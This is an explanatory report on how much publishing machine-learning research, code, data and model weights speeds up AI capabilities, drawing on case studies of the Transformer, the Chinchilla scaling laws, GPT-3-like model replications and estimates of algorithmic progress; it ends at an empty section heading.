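# Whether and how publishing machine-learning research advances AI capabilities

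## What does it mean for publishing research to speed up AI?

Machine-learning researchers make much of their work public by posting papers online, presenting them at conferences, uploading code and sometimes releasing whole trained models. Publication here means anything that makes research available outside the organisation that did it, including demonstrations and blog posts. Some people worry that publication will make AI systems dangerously capable sooner. Others reply that the results would have come out anyway, or that the benefits of openness outweigh the risk. Both positions depend on how much faster AI capabilities improve because researchers publish. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely or reliably they do it.

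Machine-learning researchers share their work openly by default. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) cites researchers' backlash against a closed-access journal and the growing number of conferences that demand code and data. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis built on 42 interviews, Shevlane describes how a team typically changes something in a familiar method, trains a model, compares its scores with those of similar models and writes a paper of about eight pages. Colleagues expect the code too, and often the model, because they need both to check the claim. Unusually for a science, the evidence researchers share is also a working system that strangers can use. Developers of the most advanced models now disclose much less than this.

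### What goes into a model

A modern language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Its architecture is the plan for how the parts of the network connect. Most leading models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for each prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs the network on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or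 that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. The developer also has to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the size of the model and the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights), and bad choices waste expensive computation.

*Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists four inputs to AI progress: computation, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Publishing affects some of these more than others. A published method can be copied with almost no effort, and researchers learn their skills partly by reading papers. Papers don't supply chips, though a striking result may persuade someone to buy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even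 a reader who knows the full method still needs funding to use it.

### What a developer can publish

Things that a developer can make public differ in how much work they leave to the recipient. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, serves as an example for most of them. From least to most usable:

- News that something works. OpenAI's results told rivals that a very large language model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. A public demo has a similar effect, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) adds that demos let developers compare the outputs of different models side by side.
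- The idea, usually in a paper. The reader learns what to build and must still build it.
- The hyperparameters. Finding good ones takes many trial runs. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, reportedly took its settings from GPT-3's because it could not afford a search of its own.
- The code. Somebody else has already found most of the bugs, although large training runs need adapting to each owner's hardware. OpenAI did not release the code for training GPT-3.
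- The data, which means text that somebody has collected, cleaned and stripped of duplicates.
- The weights. Whoever downloads these has the finished model and skips the bill for pre-training. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and sold access through an interface.

People also learn how to do the research by doing it, and they take that skill with them when they change jobs.

How easily a published item can be used is a poor guide to how much difference it makes, because recipients lack different things. Cottier studied nine models roughly similar to GPT-3. In the summary of his Rethink Priorities series, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he concludes that DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictable the gains from scaling up were. That insight was the valuable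 item for them, although it was the least usable on the list. EleutherAI's contributors, most of whom worked far less than full-time, already knew that GPT-3 worked. Cottier estimates in *Publication decisions for large language models* that working code would have saved them considerably more time than it would have saved Meta.

### Earlier than when?

Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without a publication. Nobody observes when the capability would have arrived otherwise. Suppose one laboratory publishes a training method in January, and a second laboratory, already working on the same problem, would have published it in July. Publication then brought the method forward by six months at most, and brought the resulting capability forward by less if developers were waiting for chips in the meantime. Without publication, the method would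 seldom have stayed completely secret, since staff move between companies and authors may delay a paper instead of withholding it permanently.

So wide use of a published method is evidence of diffusion, the spread of an idea or a model from its originator to others, but it does not show how long the users would have waited without the publication. They might have found the method themselves within weeks or used something nearly as good.

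### Moving the frontier and catching up with it

Arguments about acceleration often conflate two effects. Publishing research can advance the frontier, so that the world's best systems improve sooner. It can also help followers, the developers trying to match what others have already done. A release may do a lot of one and hardly any of the other.

Publishing a model can help other researchers catch up without doing much to advance the state of the art, as Meta's OPT-175B illustrates. Meta built it to replicate GPT-3 and in May 2022 offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, about two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months of that announcement. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B, and few of them could have trained anything like it. He also judges that such releases did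 little to speed up the next generation of models at the leading companies, which by then had better ones. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is an even clearer case of catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but that it can spread advanced capabilities quickly, even from models with private weights.

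Methods are different because a leader can use them too. Cottier argues that AI research is broad and that spending more on it does not produce insights at a reliable rate, so even the developer who is ahead overall is unlikely to be first to every insight it needs. That developer advances faster by using what others publish, including what its followers publish.

Followers can also push the frontier indirectly, through competition. When a follower narrows the gap, the leader stands to lose customers, so it spends more or moves sooner. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, together with its weights and a research paper. R1 was immediately compared with the best American models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competitor "invigorating" and wrote that "we will pull up some releases",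 according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. His remark supports only part of this explanation. BGR, a technology news site, guessed that he had in mind o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled, and releasing a finished model early is a smaller step than developing the next one early. Cottier also notes that a good, freely available model can reduce competition, because a company that only wants to use current AI then has less reason to build its own. He still expects rivalry over sales and national security to persist.

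### Three pathways

Publication can speed progress by three routes, or pathways: it spreads knowledge and tools, it raises demand and investment, and it trains people.

The optimizer Muon is an example of how publishing spreads knowledge and tools. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes its history. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanoGPT, a compact program for training a small language model, and challenged others to train the model more efficiently. Keller Jordan and others wrote Muon as a branch of that code. Adam, the standard optimizer of the previous decade, flattens each grid of weights into one long list, while Muon keeps the grid and uses its geometry to take bigger steps without destabilising the training. Mathematicians at the Foundation's own Flatiron Institute then found a better approximation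 for Muon's central calculation. The record for training nanoGPT fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes. According to PyTorch's site, DeepSpeed, a public software library for large training runs, now supports Muon, so its users don't have to write their own version.

Large developers have adopted Muon. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the models whose technical reports document it. All four come from Chinese companies that publish such reports; a company that publishes none could be using Muon without outsiders knowing. How much Muon saves at that scale is less certain than the nanoGPT record suggests. The same paper warns that practitioners still lack guidance on when Muon is more efficient than AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam.

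DeepSeek's R1 also shows the role of demand. Within about a week of the launch, the company's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Users can bring in revenue to spend on chips and researchers. But the effect on investment may not be positive. BGR attributed a plunge in several large technology companies' share prices to the R1 paper's claim of a very low training cost.

Publishing can also help companies recruit talent. Jordan now works at OpenAI, and although it is not on record whether Muon got him the job, employers do treat publications as a credential. Shevlane quotes job advertisements that prefer applicants with first-author papers at the main AI conferences, and the first author is often the junior researcher who did most of the work. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) report that over 45 percent of publications at academic AI conferences involve researchers from industry.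 Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that industry increasingly attracts the younger ones. A student can learn skills by doing publishable research and later use them at a company that keeps its own results private.

The pathways overlap in practice. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that most accelerated the GPT-3-like models he studied, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source training tools. People who see such publicity learn that the approach works and have more reason to fund a similar model. The ranking is one analyst's reading of nine cases from 2020 to 2022.

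### One paper, or the habit of publishing

People who think publication hardly matters are usually thinking of a single paper. Many teams read the same literature, use similar hardware and work on the same benchmarks, so if one team withholds a result, another will probably find it before long. Researchers call this multiple discovery. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more computation and data), another developer would have taken six months to discover either one, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. This is a personal estimate with a wide range, and it concerns two unusually influential papers. For an ordinary conference paper, the delay would presumably be much shorter or would not matter to anyone.

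People who think publication matters a great deal tend to mean the norm of publishing. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, describes publication norms as concerning when, how and where researchers publish. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposal for grading how open a model is, asserts but does not measure that public access to papers has helped the field advance, including many of the improvements to the transformer since its invention. Cottier's best guess was also that, under the norms of 2022, diffusion would speed up capabilities progress overall.

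These claims are compatible because one compares the actual world with a world missing a single paper, and the other compares it with a world missing most papers. Rivals can quickly rediscover one withheld result largely because they have read all the others. In defining multiple discovery, Cottier says he thinks it probably happens partly because both discoverers draw on the same earlier work. If ten laboratories each find one useful trick a year and one keeps its trick secret, the other nine lose a tenth of what would have been shared and may well recover it. If all ten keep their tricks secret, each starts the next year with only its own trick and whatever it has rediscovered. Adding up the small effects of withholding each paper alone would miss most of that loss.

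Even so, the norm of publishing may not have a large effect. If chips limit the speed of progress, laboratories might have found most of the techniques without it while they waited for hardware that could exploit them. But showing that one paper has little effect doesn't show that the norm has little effect. An author deciding whether to post a paper has to consider only that paper, and may be right that holding it back would change very little. A conference, a government or a company with hundreds of researchers sets a rule for many papers at once. The argument that somebody else would have published the work is much weaker there, because the rule may bind that other person too.

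## How do published ideas enter other developers' systems?

A published method improves another company's model only after somebody there has read about it, rebuilt it in the company's own code, tried it on small models and risked an expensive training run on it. Each step takes skill and equipment that a paper doesn't supply. Economists call an organisation's ability to understand and use outside research its absorptive capacity, and differences in this capacity mean that two developers can get very different amounts out of the same paper.

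### From paper to training run

Reading a paper takes little effort, but picking out the papers that matter is hard. Most papers on new methods report an improvement over some baseline, usually in a narrow setting. A reader who has been struggling with the same problem can judge much better which results will carry over to other settings.

Rebuilding a method takes more than copying an equation, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split it across hundreds or thousands of chips, and any new component has to work with that split. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) describes running such clusters as a discipline of its own that needs dedicated staff. University groups seldom have such staff. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industrial laboratories working alone produced 16 and academic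 institutions working alone produced one. Academics could read the same papers as everyone else, but that was clearly not enough to match industry's output. Universities also had much less money for chips, so the figures don't isolate the effect of engineering skill.

Developers next test the method at small scale, which is easy for some methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Nine took negligible computation to develop. Most of the nine make a calculation faster without changing its result, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that it still learns. The developer may still need a lot of hardware. One of these methods, which combines several ways of splitting a model across chips, came from experiments on the equivalent of almost 500 Nvidia H100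 chips.

Testing a method that changes what a model learns requires real training runs. The developer trains small models with and without the change and compares their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. These tests can easily mislead. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss methods that work only on larger models. The essay suggests that training a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

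Improvements also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several well-known improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, which predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computation. When they put all the improvements into one model, the saving was 7.9-fold. They also warn that the choice of hyperparameters can determine which method looks better. Researchers long believed that a simple optimizer called SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Repeating a test at several sizes and with several settings takes many chips, so developers without them have to guess whether an improvement will help.

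Mistakes are most expensive in the full-size run. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that models that trained smoothly when small can become unstable or run out of memory when scaled up. A method that another developer has already used in a large model is therefore less risky than one tested only on small models. A detailed technical report on a large model that uses a method can be more useful to a rival than the paper that introduced it.

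### The Transformer

Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, updating a running summary stored as a fixed-size list of numbers. The standard version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds gates that control what the summary keeps and drops. Step 1,000 can't begin until step 999 has finished, so recurrent networks can't take full advantage of modern AI chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the first token can also be lost, because by step 1,000 the summary has been updated another 999 times.

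The Transformer does not keep a running summary. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the key of every token it is allowed to use, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The result for that token is the average of those tokens' values, weighted by the proportions. Information from the first token can reach the thousandth in a single step. During training, the whole text is already available, so the chip can work on every position at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

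Google's researchers built the transformer architecture for translation. Neil writes in *The New Yorker* that Alec Radford of OpenAI began experimenting with it soon afterwards, training it on 7,000 unpublished books to predict the next word instead of translating. Trying it out did not require a large budget. Barnett notes that the Google team had trained all its models on one machine with eight graphics chips.

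OpenAI was also unusually ready for the idea. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's summary of a 2023 *Wired* profile, Radford had already been trying to build a generative language model, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, immediately recognized the Transformer's value. Participants' memories six years after a success are weak evidence of who recognized what at the time, but the dates are consistent with OpenAI starting quickly. The Transformer paper appeared on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI's paper on the first GPT followed on 11 June 2018.

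OpenAI took the Transformer architecture from Google's paper and developed a different use for it. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues addressed the problem that unlabelled text is abundant but labelled examples for any particular task are scarce. They first trained the model to predict text in general, then adjusted it on the labelled examples for each task. Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), which excerpts the *Wired* profile, mentions that the material for this second stage included questions and answers from the website Quora. Google also used the Transformer, in a model called BERT that it built into its search engine in 2019, but the launch of ChatGPT still surprised the company, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, an article on Google DeepMind's later limits on publishing.

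The Transformer displaced the LSTM partly because it can use many chips at once. It also needs fewer calculations to reach the same performance, and this advantage appears to grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, very small by current standards, and plotted loss against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Both followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the Transformer's line was steeper. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the lines to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. These figures count operations, not hours, so they exclude the time the Transformer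 saves by working in parallel.

### Scaling laws

The scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, in what became known as the Chinchilla paper, predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for having finite data. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes.

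A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Doubling the model's size therefore halves the number of tokens the developer can train it on.

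In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential paper that advised putting most of any additional computation into a larger model and comparatively little into more text. The Chinchilla paper concluded that model and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later researchers traced the disagreement to details of Kaplan's experiments: the models were small, the parameter count left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and every run, whatever its length, spent the same initial period raising its learning rate.

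DeepMind demonstrated the difference with two of its own models:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla and Gopher had nearly the same training budget, given how rough the formula for estimating it is. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on almost five times as much text, and it performed better. It also took less compute to run, since the compute needed to produce each word depends on the number of parameters.

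The Chinchilla laws were far easier to adopt than the Transformer, because a developer that could already train large models only had to change its planned model size and amount of training data, and find more text. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the laws took about 10²³ operations, some 2,600 times his figure for the Transformer paper. A university group could not have afforded those experiments, but publication made the result free to every other developer.

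Barnett lists the Chinchilla scaling laws among the methods behind Meta's Llama 3, together with new scaling laws that Meta fitted for that model, so Meta used the published approach and also paid to measure the numbers again. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens to each parameter became a standard comparison, and *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) still uses it as the reference line on a chart of models from Llama 3.1 to GLM-5. Developers now exceed the ratio on purpose, and Patel and Han write that frontier models go up to 100 times past it. The Chinchilla rule minimises only the cost of training. A company that will run its model for millions of users, or generate huge amounts of text with it during reinforcement learning, saves money overall by training a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends.

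Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that following the Chinchilla law instead of Kaplan's cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets and almost no saving for small models, where the two recipes roughly agree. Both figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, but Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models, outsiders don't know which recipe the developer used.

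### Borrowed parts in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett's catalogue gives a fuller picture of how much a large model draws on other people's papers, because it includes only methods that the developers reported using or cited as inspiration. Of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five, and the other twelve came from elsewhere. Some of the twelve were old, such as the technique for splitting words into tokens, which dates from a 2015 British university paper. Others were recent. Industrial researchers in the United States and France published multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, in April 2024, and DeepSeek reported its own variant that December. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work, so the count of five in 17 probably overstates DeepSeek's share.

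Most of the 36 methods came from companies. Barnett classifies only seven as originating in academia, though these include the optimizer AdamW and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. About half of the 36 took no more computation to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Teams without a frontier developer's budget can therefore develop methods that reach the largest models through publication. However, Barnett counts only the experiments described in the original papers, and confirming that a method still works in a large model usually takes much more computation.

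American companies have also adopted methods from Chinese ones. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs a way to represent each token's position. Researchers at a Chinese company published one such method, rotary position embedding, in February 2021. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score for a pair of tokens reflects the distance between them. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use it. The evidence for Llama is good because Meta described its architecture in detail.

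DeepSeek's own later inventions are harder to trace. In May 2024 it published multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values that a model keeps in memory as it generates text. If a developer that describes its architecture adopts the method, its technical report will show this. For developers that keep their architectures secret, the evidence has to come from a leak or an employee, and a similar speed or price proves little.

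### How much of the progress came from published ideas?

Researchers measure how much borrowed methods contribute as algorithmic progress, the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If better methods halve that computation, a developer with the same chips can train as if it had twice as many, and its "effective compute" has doubled.

Ho and colleagues (2024) collected results on standard text-prediction tests for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size, amount of training text and date. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula, changed only to let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow by a constant percentage every year even when the actual numbers stayed the same. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3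 months. Extrapolating from a slightly faster estimate, which pools their ten best versions, they put the total saving between 2014 and 2023 at around 22,000-fold, but they caution that they did not directly observe a saving that large anywhere in their data. The computation used in training grew about a million-fold in the same period, so they credit more of the overall improvement to added computation than to methods.

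A later paper with the same first author, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), uses broader tests and aims to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark. The difference between the two numbers predicts the model's score, which should be 50 percent when they are equal.

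To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them shows how many times more computation each unit of capability requires. Any gains in frontier models beyond what added computation explains must have come from better methods or data. The central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Much of this uncertainty comes from Llama 3.1, which implies a rate of about twentyfold a year, while the two earlier generations imply four- or fivefold. The researchers don't know why the rates differ.

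Other estimates also come out at several-fold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay, argues that some of these figures measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and another concerns the cost of running it, which developers have cut largely through distillation. The Epoch AI essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author's best guess, with post-training included, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

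None of this work separates gains from published methods from gains from unpublished ones. Gundlach and colleagues come closer by estimating how much of the total gain particular published inventions can explain. In small models, these inventions explain very little. The researchers removed the standard improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. Everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, came to less than a factor of ten combined. Even after adding generous estimates from other studies for better data and other changes they did not test, the total stays below 100, far below 22,000.

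Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that a few inventions yield larger gains in larger training runs. They extended the LSTM and Transformer curves to 2023 budgets, added the other gains they could calculate or take from the literature, and found a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, the move to Chinchilla's rule for 3.7, and everything else they included for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes make up 88 percent.

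If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from two ideas that Google and DeepMind published, and much of the later gain required no further publication. The Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 computing budgets and several hundred times as efficient at 2023 budgets, and the difference came from buying more chips. Mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that run only part of the network for each token, show the same pattern. As budgets grow, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. If publication had stopped in 2018, an analyst comparing new models with LSTMs would probably still have recorded rapid algorithmic progress for years.

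Some methods help more in larger training runs, which affects who gains from their publication. Anyone could read the Transformer paper, but the benefit went mainly to developers who could afford large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, methods improved only about twentyfold over a decade in which hardware improved about thirtyfold.

The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, though. In its essay on an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while 2023 budgets were around 10²², so a slight error in the slope of either line changes the answer a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slopes 25 percent larger or smaller, the two inventions still accounted for most of the gain. They could not rule out that large LSTMs would be less far behind if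 they were tuned as carefully as Transformers have been.

### What the estimates leave out

Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that they could not tell from their method whether models were using text more efficiently or getting better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data is the main cause, and attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up models and data. He thinks algorithms have contributed more since then, through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and the Muon optimizer.

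Patel and Han tested the question directly, using only public materials. They chose representative open model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, starting with those of GPT-2 and ending with the OLMo-2 recipe and the UltraFineWeb collection. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text cut the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The recipe figure fits what Gundlach and colleagues found for changes made after the Transformer. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre material, and that newer recipes are valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible.

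With training recipe and text combined, Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold improvement a year, compared with roughly threefold in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. Ho and colleagues also took their data largely from published papers, and Patel and Han worked at a scale where several of the newer techniques provide no benefit, so the difference should not be attributed to secret methods.

Public collections of text are probably a poor guide to what frontier developers use. The Epoch AI essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. If a developer publishes its method of filtering text but not the text itself, a rival that copies the method still has to collect or buy its own text.

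Post-training is the largest omission from these estimates. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper excluded it, and so did Gundlach and colleagues. Later estimates capture some of it, but developers disclose too little about their post-training computation for anyone to work out a trend. Post-training has mattered a great deal since late 2024. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of improvement. This is an analyst firm's account, and OpenAI doesn't publish such details. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pre-training computation. DeepSeek's R1 paper published a method for training such a model, but none of these figures show how much other developers took from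 it.

These studies could hardly include unpublished methods. Barnett could study only models whose developers had described them, and he notes that laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often work at the largest scales, so their internal innovations could take a different amount of computation to develop. Gundlach and colleagues could test only inventions they had heard of. The earlier figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times their total. They attribute the gap to some mixture of better data, errors in the slopes, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions they did not count. A secret method could be among those small inventions, but their experiments can't separate it from the rest.

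## What do released code, data and models save other developers?

A developer that adopts a published idea still has to find settings that work, write a training program and collect text. It can skip some of this work if others have released theirs. In 2022 Ben Cottier tried to estimate the savings in a study for Rethink Priorities of how models like GPT-3 spread. He did most of the research before ChatGPT came out, and most of his figures are his own judgements.

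### What the developers of nine models released

Cottier built a database of what the developers of GPT-3 and eight similar models disclosed, what the computation cost and how many people did the work. Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text token by token, ran its whole network for every token and used at least 10²³ operations in training. Seven of the nine models met this definition. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI finished in February 2022, did not meet it and had about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but it was valuable to the study because a loose group of part-time contributors had built it. Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience with large language models.

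In all nine cases, the developer published details of the architecture, training process and hyperparameters. But five of the nine kept their training code private, and only EleutherAI released its full training dataset. Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model whose weights were available to outsiders before OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3.

Many developers now release a model's weights but not its training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. None of the releases includes a full account of the training data.

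### Hyperparameters, code and data

Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters of a GPT-3-like model saves a replicator 8 percent of its total computing bill, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent. The estimate depends heavily on the recollection of one researcher who had trained large models in industry, who told him that finding good hyperparameters takes maybe 10 percent of a project's computation. Cottier gave that answer three times the weight of his own guess of 35 percent, which produced 16 percent. He then halved the result because a replicator without GPT-3's hyperparameters could have started from those of another published model. He thinks Meta spent $6 million on computation for OPT-175B, including trial runs. Combining his ranges for that spending and for the percentage saved gives a saving of about $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

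Researchers also had rules of thumb for choosing training settings by then. OpenAI itself relied on earlier published findings that larger models can usually learn from bigger batches of text but need a lower learning rate.

For code and data, Cottier estimated time instead of money:

| Item | Developer | Effect on the project | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, which OpenAI published | EleutherAI | 2 weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |
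| GPT-3's training code, which OpenAI withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, which OpenAI withheld | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large text collections and the code to process them, which nobody had released | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |

Even these central figures are uncertain. Cottier's summary gives the saving from hyperparameters as one month, with an interval of zero to three months, but his detailed account gives two weeks, the figure used in the table.

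Cottier attributes the difference between EleutherAI and Meta to experience and staff. An experienced team already has training code from earlier models and knows which parts tend to break, while a first-time team has to discover its mistakes. Some are hard to notice because training continues but produces a worse model. Released code contains fixes for mistakes its developers have already made.

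Skilled organisations benefit more from a published paper, but released code saves the most effort for teams that would have found it hardest to rebuild the method themselves, because much of the rebuilding is already done.

Experience also saves money, because failed runs waste chip time. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for computation would have required the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failures and less efficient training, and roughly four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. If released code prevents some of the failures, a less experienced team can manage on a smaller budget.

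But the table probably exaggerates how much more EleutherAI had to gain, because the two savings are about the same relative to the length of each project. EleutherAI worked on its code from December 2020 to February 2022, so two months is about a seventh of the project. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers about 11 weeks, so two weeks is nearly a fifth. The same amount of saved labour also shortens a part-time project like EleutherAI's by more weeks.

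Cottier expected the leading developers to gain very little from code released a year or more after the model it was for. He was 90 percent confident that such releases would speed up new models from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic by a month at most, because those companies had private code that did the same job. He made an exception for code with a major efficiency improvement that even a leading developer had not thought of, but he found no strong evidence of this in the cases he studied.

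The data estimate is based mainly on the Pile, a text collection that EleutherAI assembled without funding and released. Removing duplicates alone took several days of computation, and Cottier guesses that the whole process took at least ten times as long. Meta later used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, which may have saved Meta more than a week. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which other people's datasets, software and smaller models help developers replicate a model faster, even if the model's original developer releases none of these things.

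Text was cheap compared with computation in 2022. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's unprocessed text cost around $660,000 to produce, and that the computation for a typical project cost about 31 times as much. Frontier developers now spend far more on data, so a follower that has to produce its own data probably loses more than four weeks.

All these savings were small compared with the fall in the price of computation. By Cottier's estimates, GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's, two years later, cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much. He credits part of the drop to better chips and thinks published insights and open-source software also made the job easier. Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. If Meta got the full benefit, the chips alone would account for nearly all of the drop.

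### Software that leaders use too

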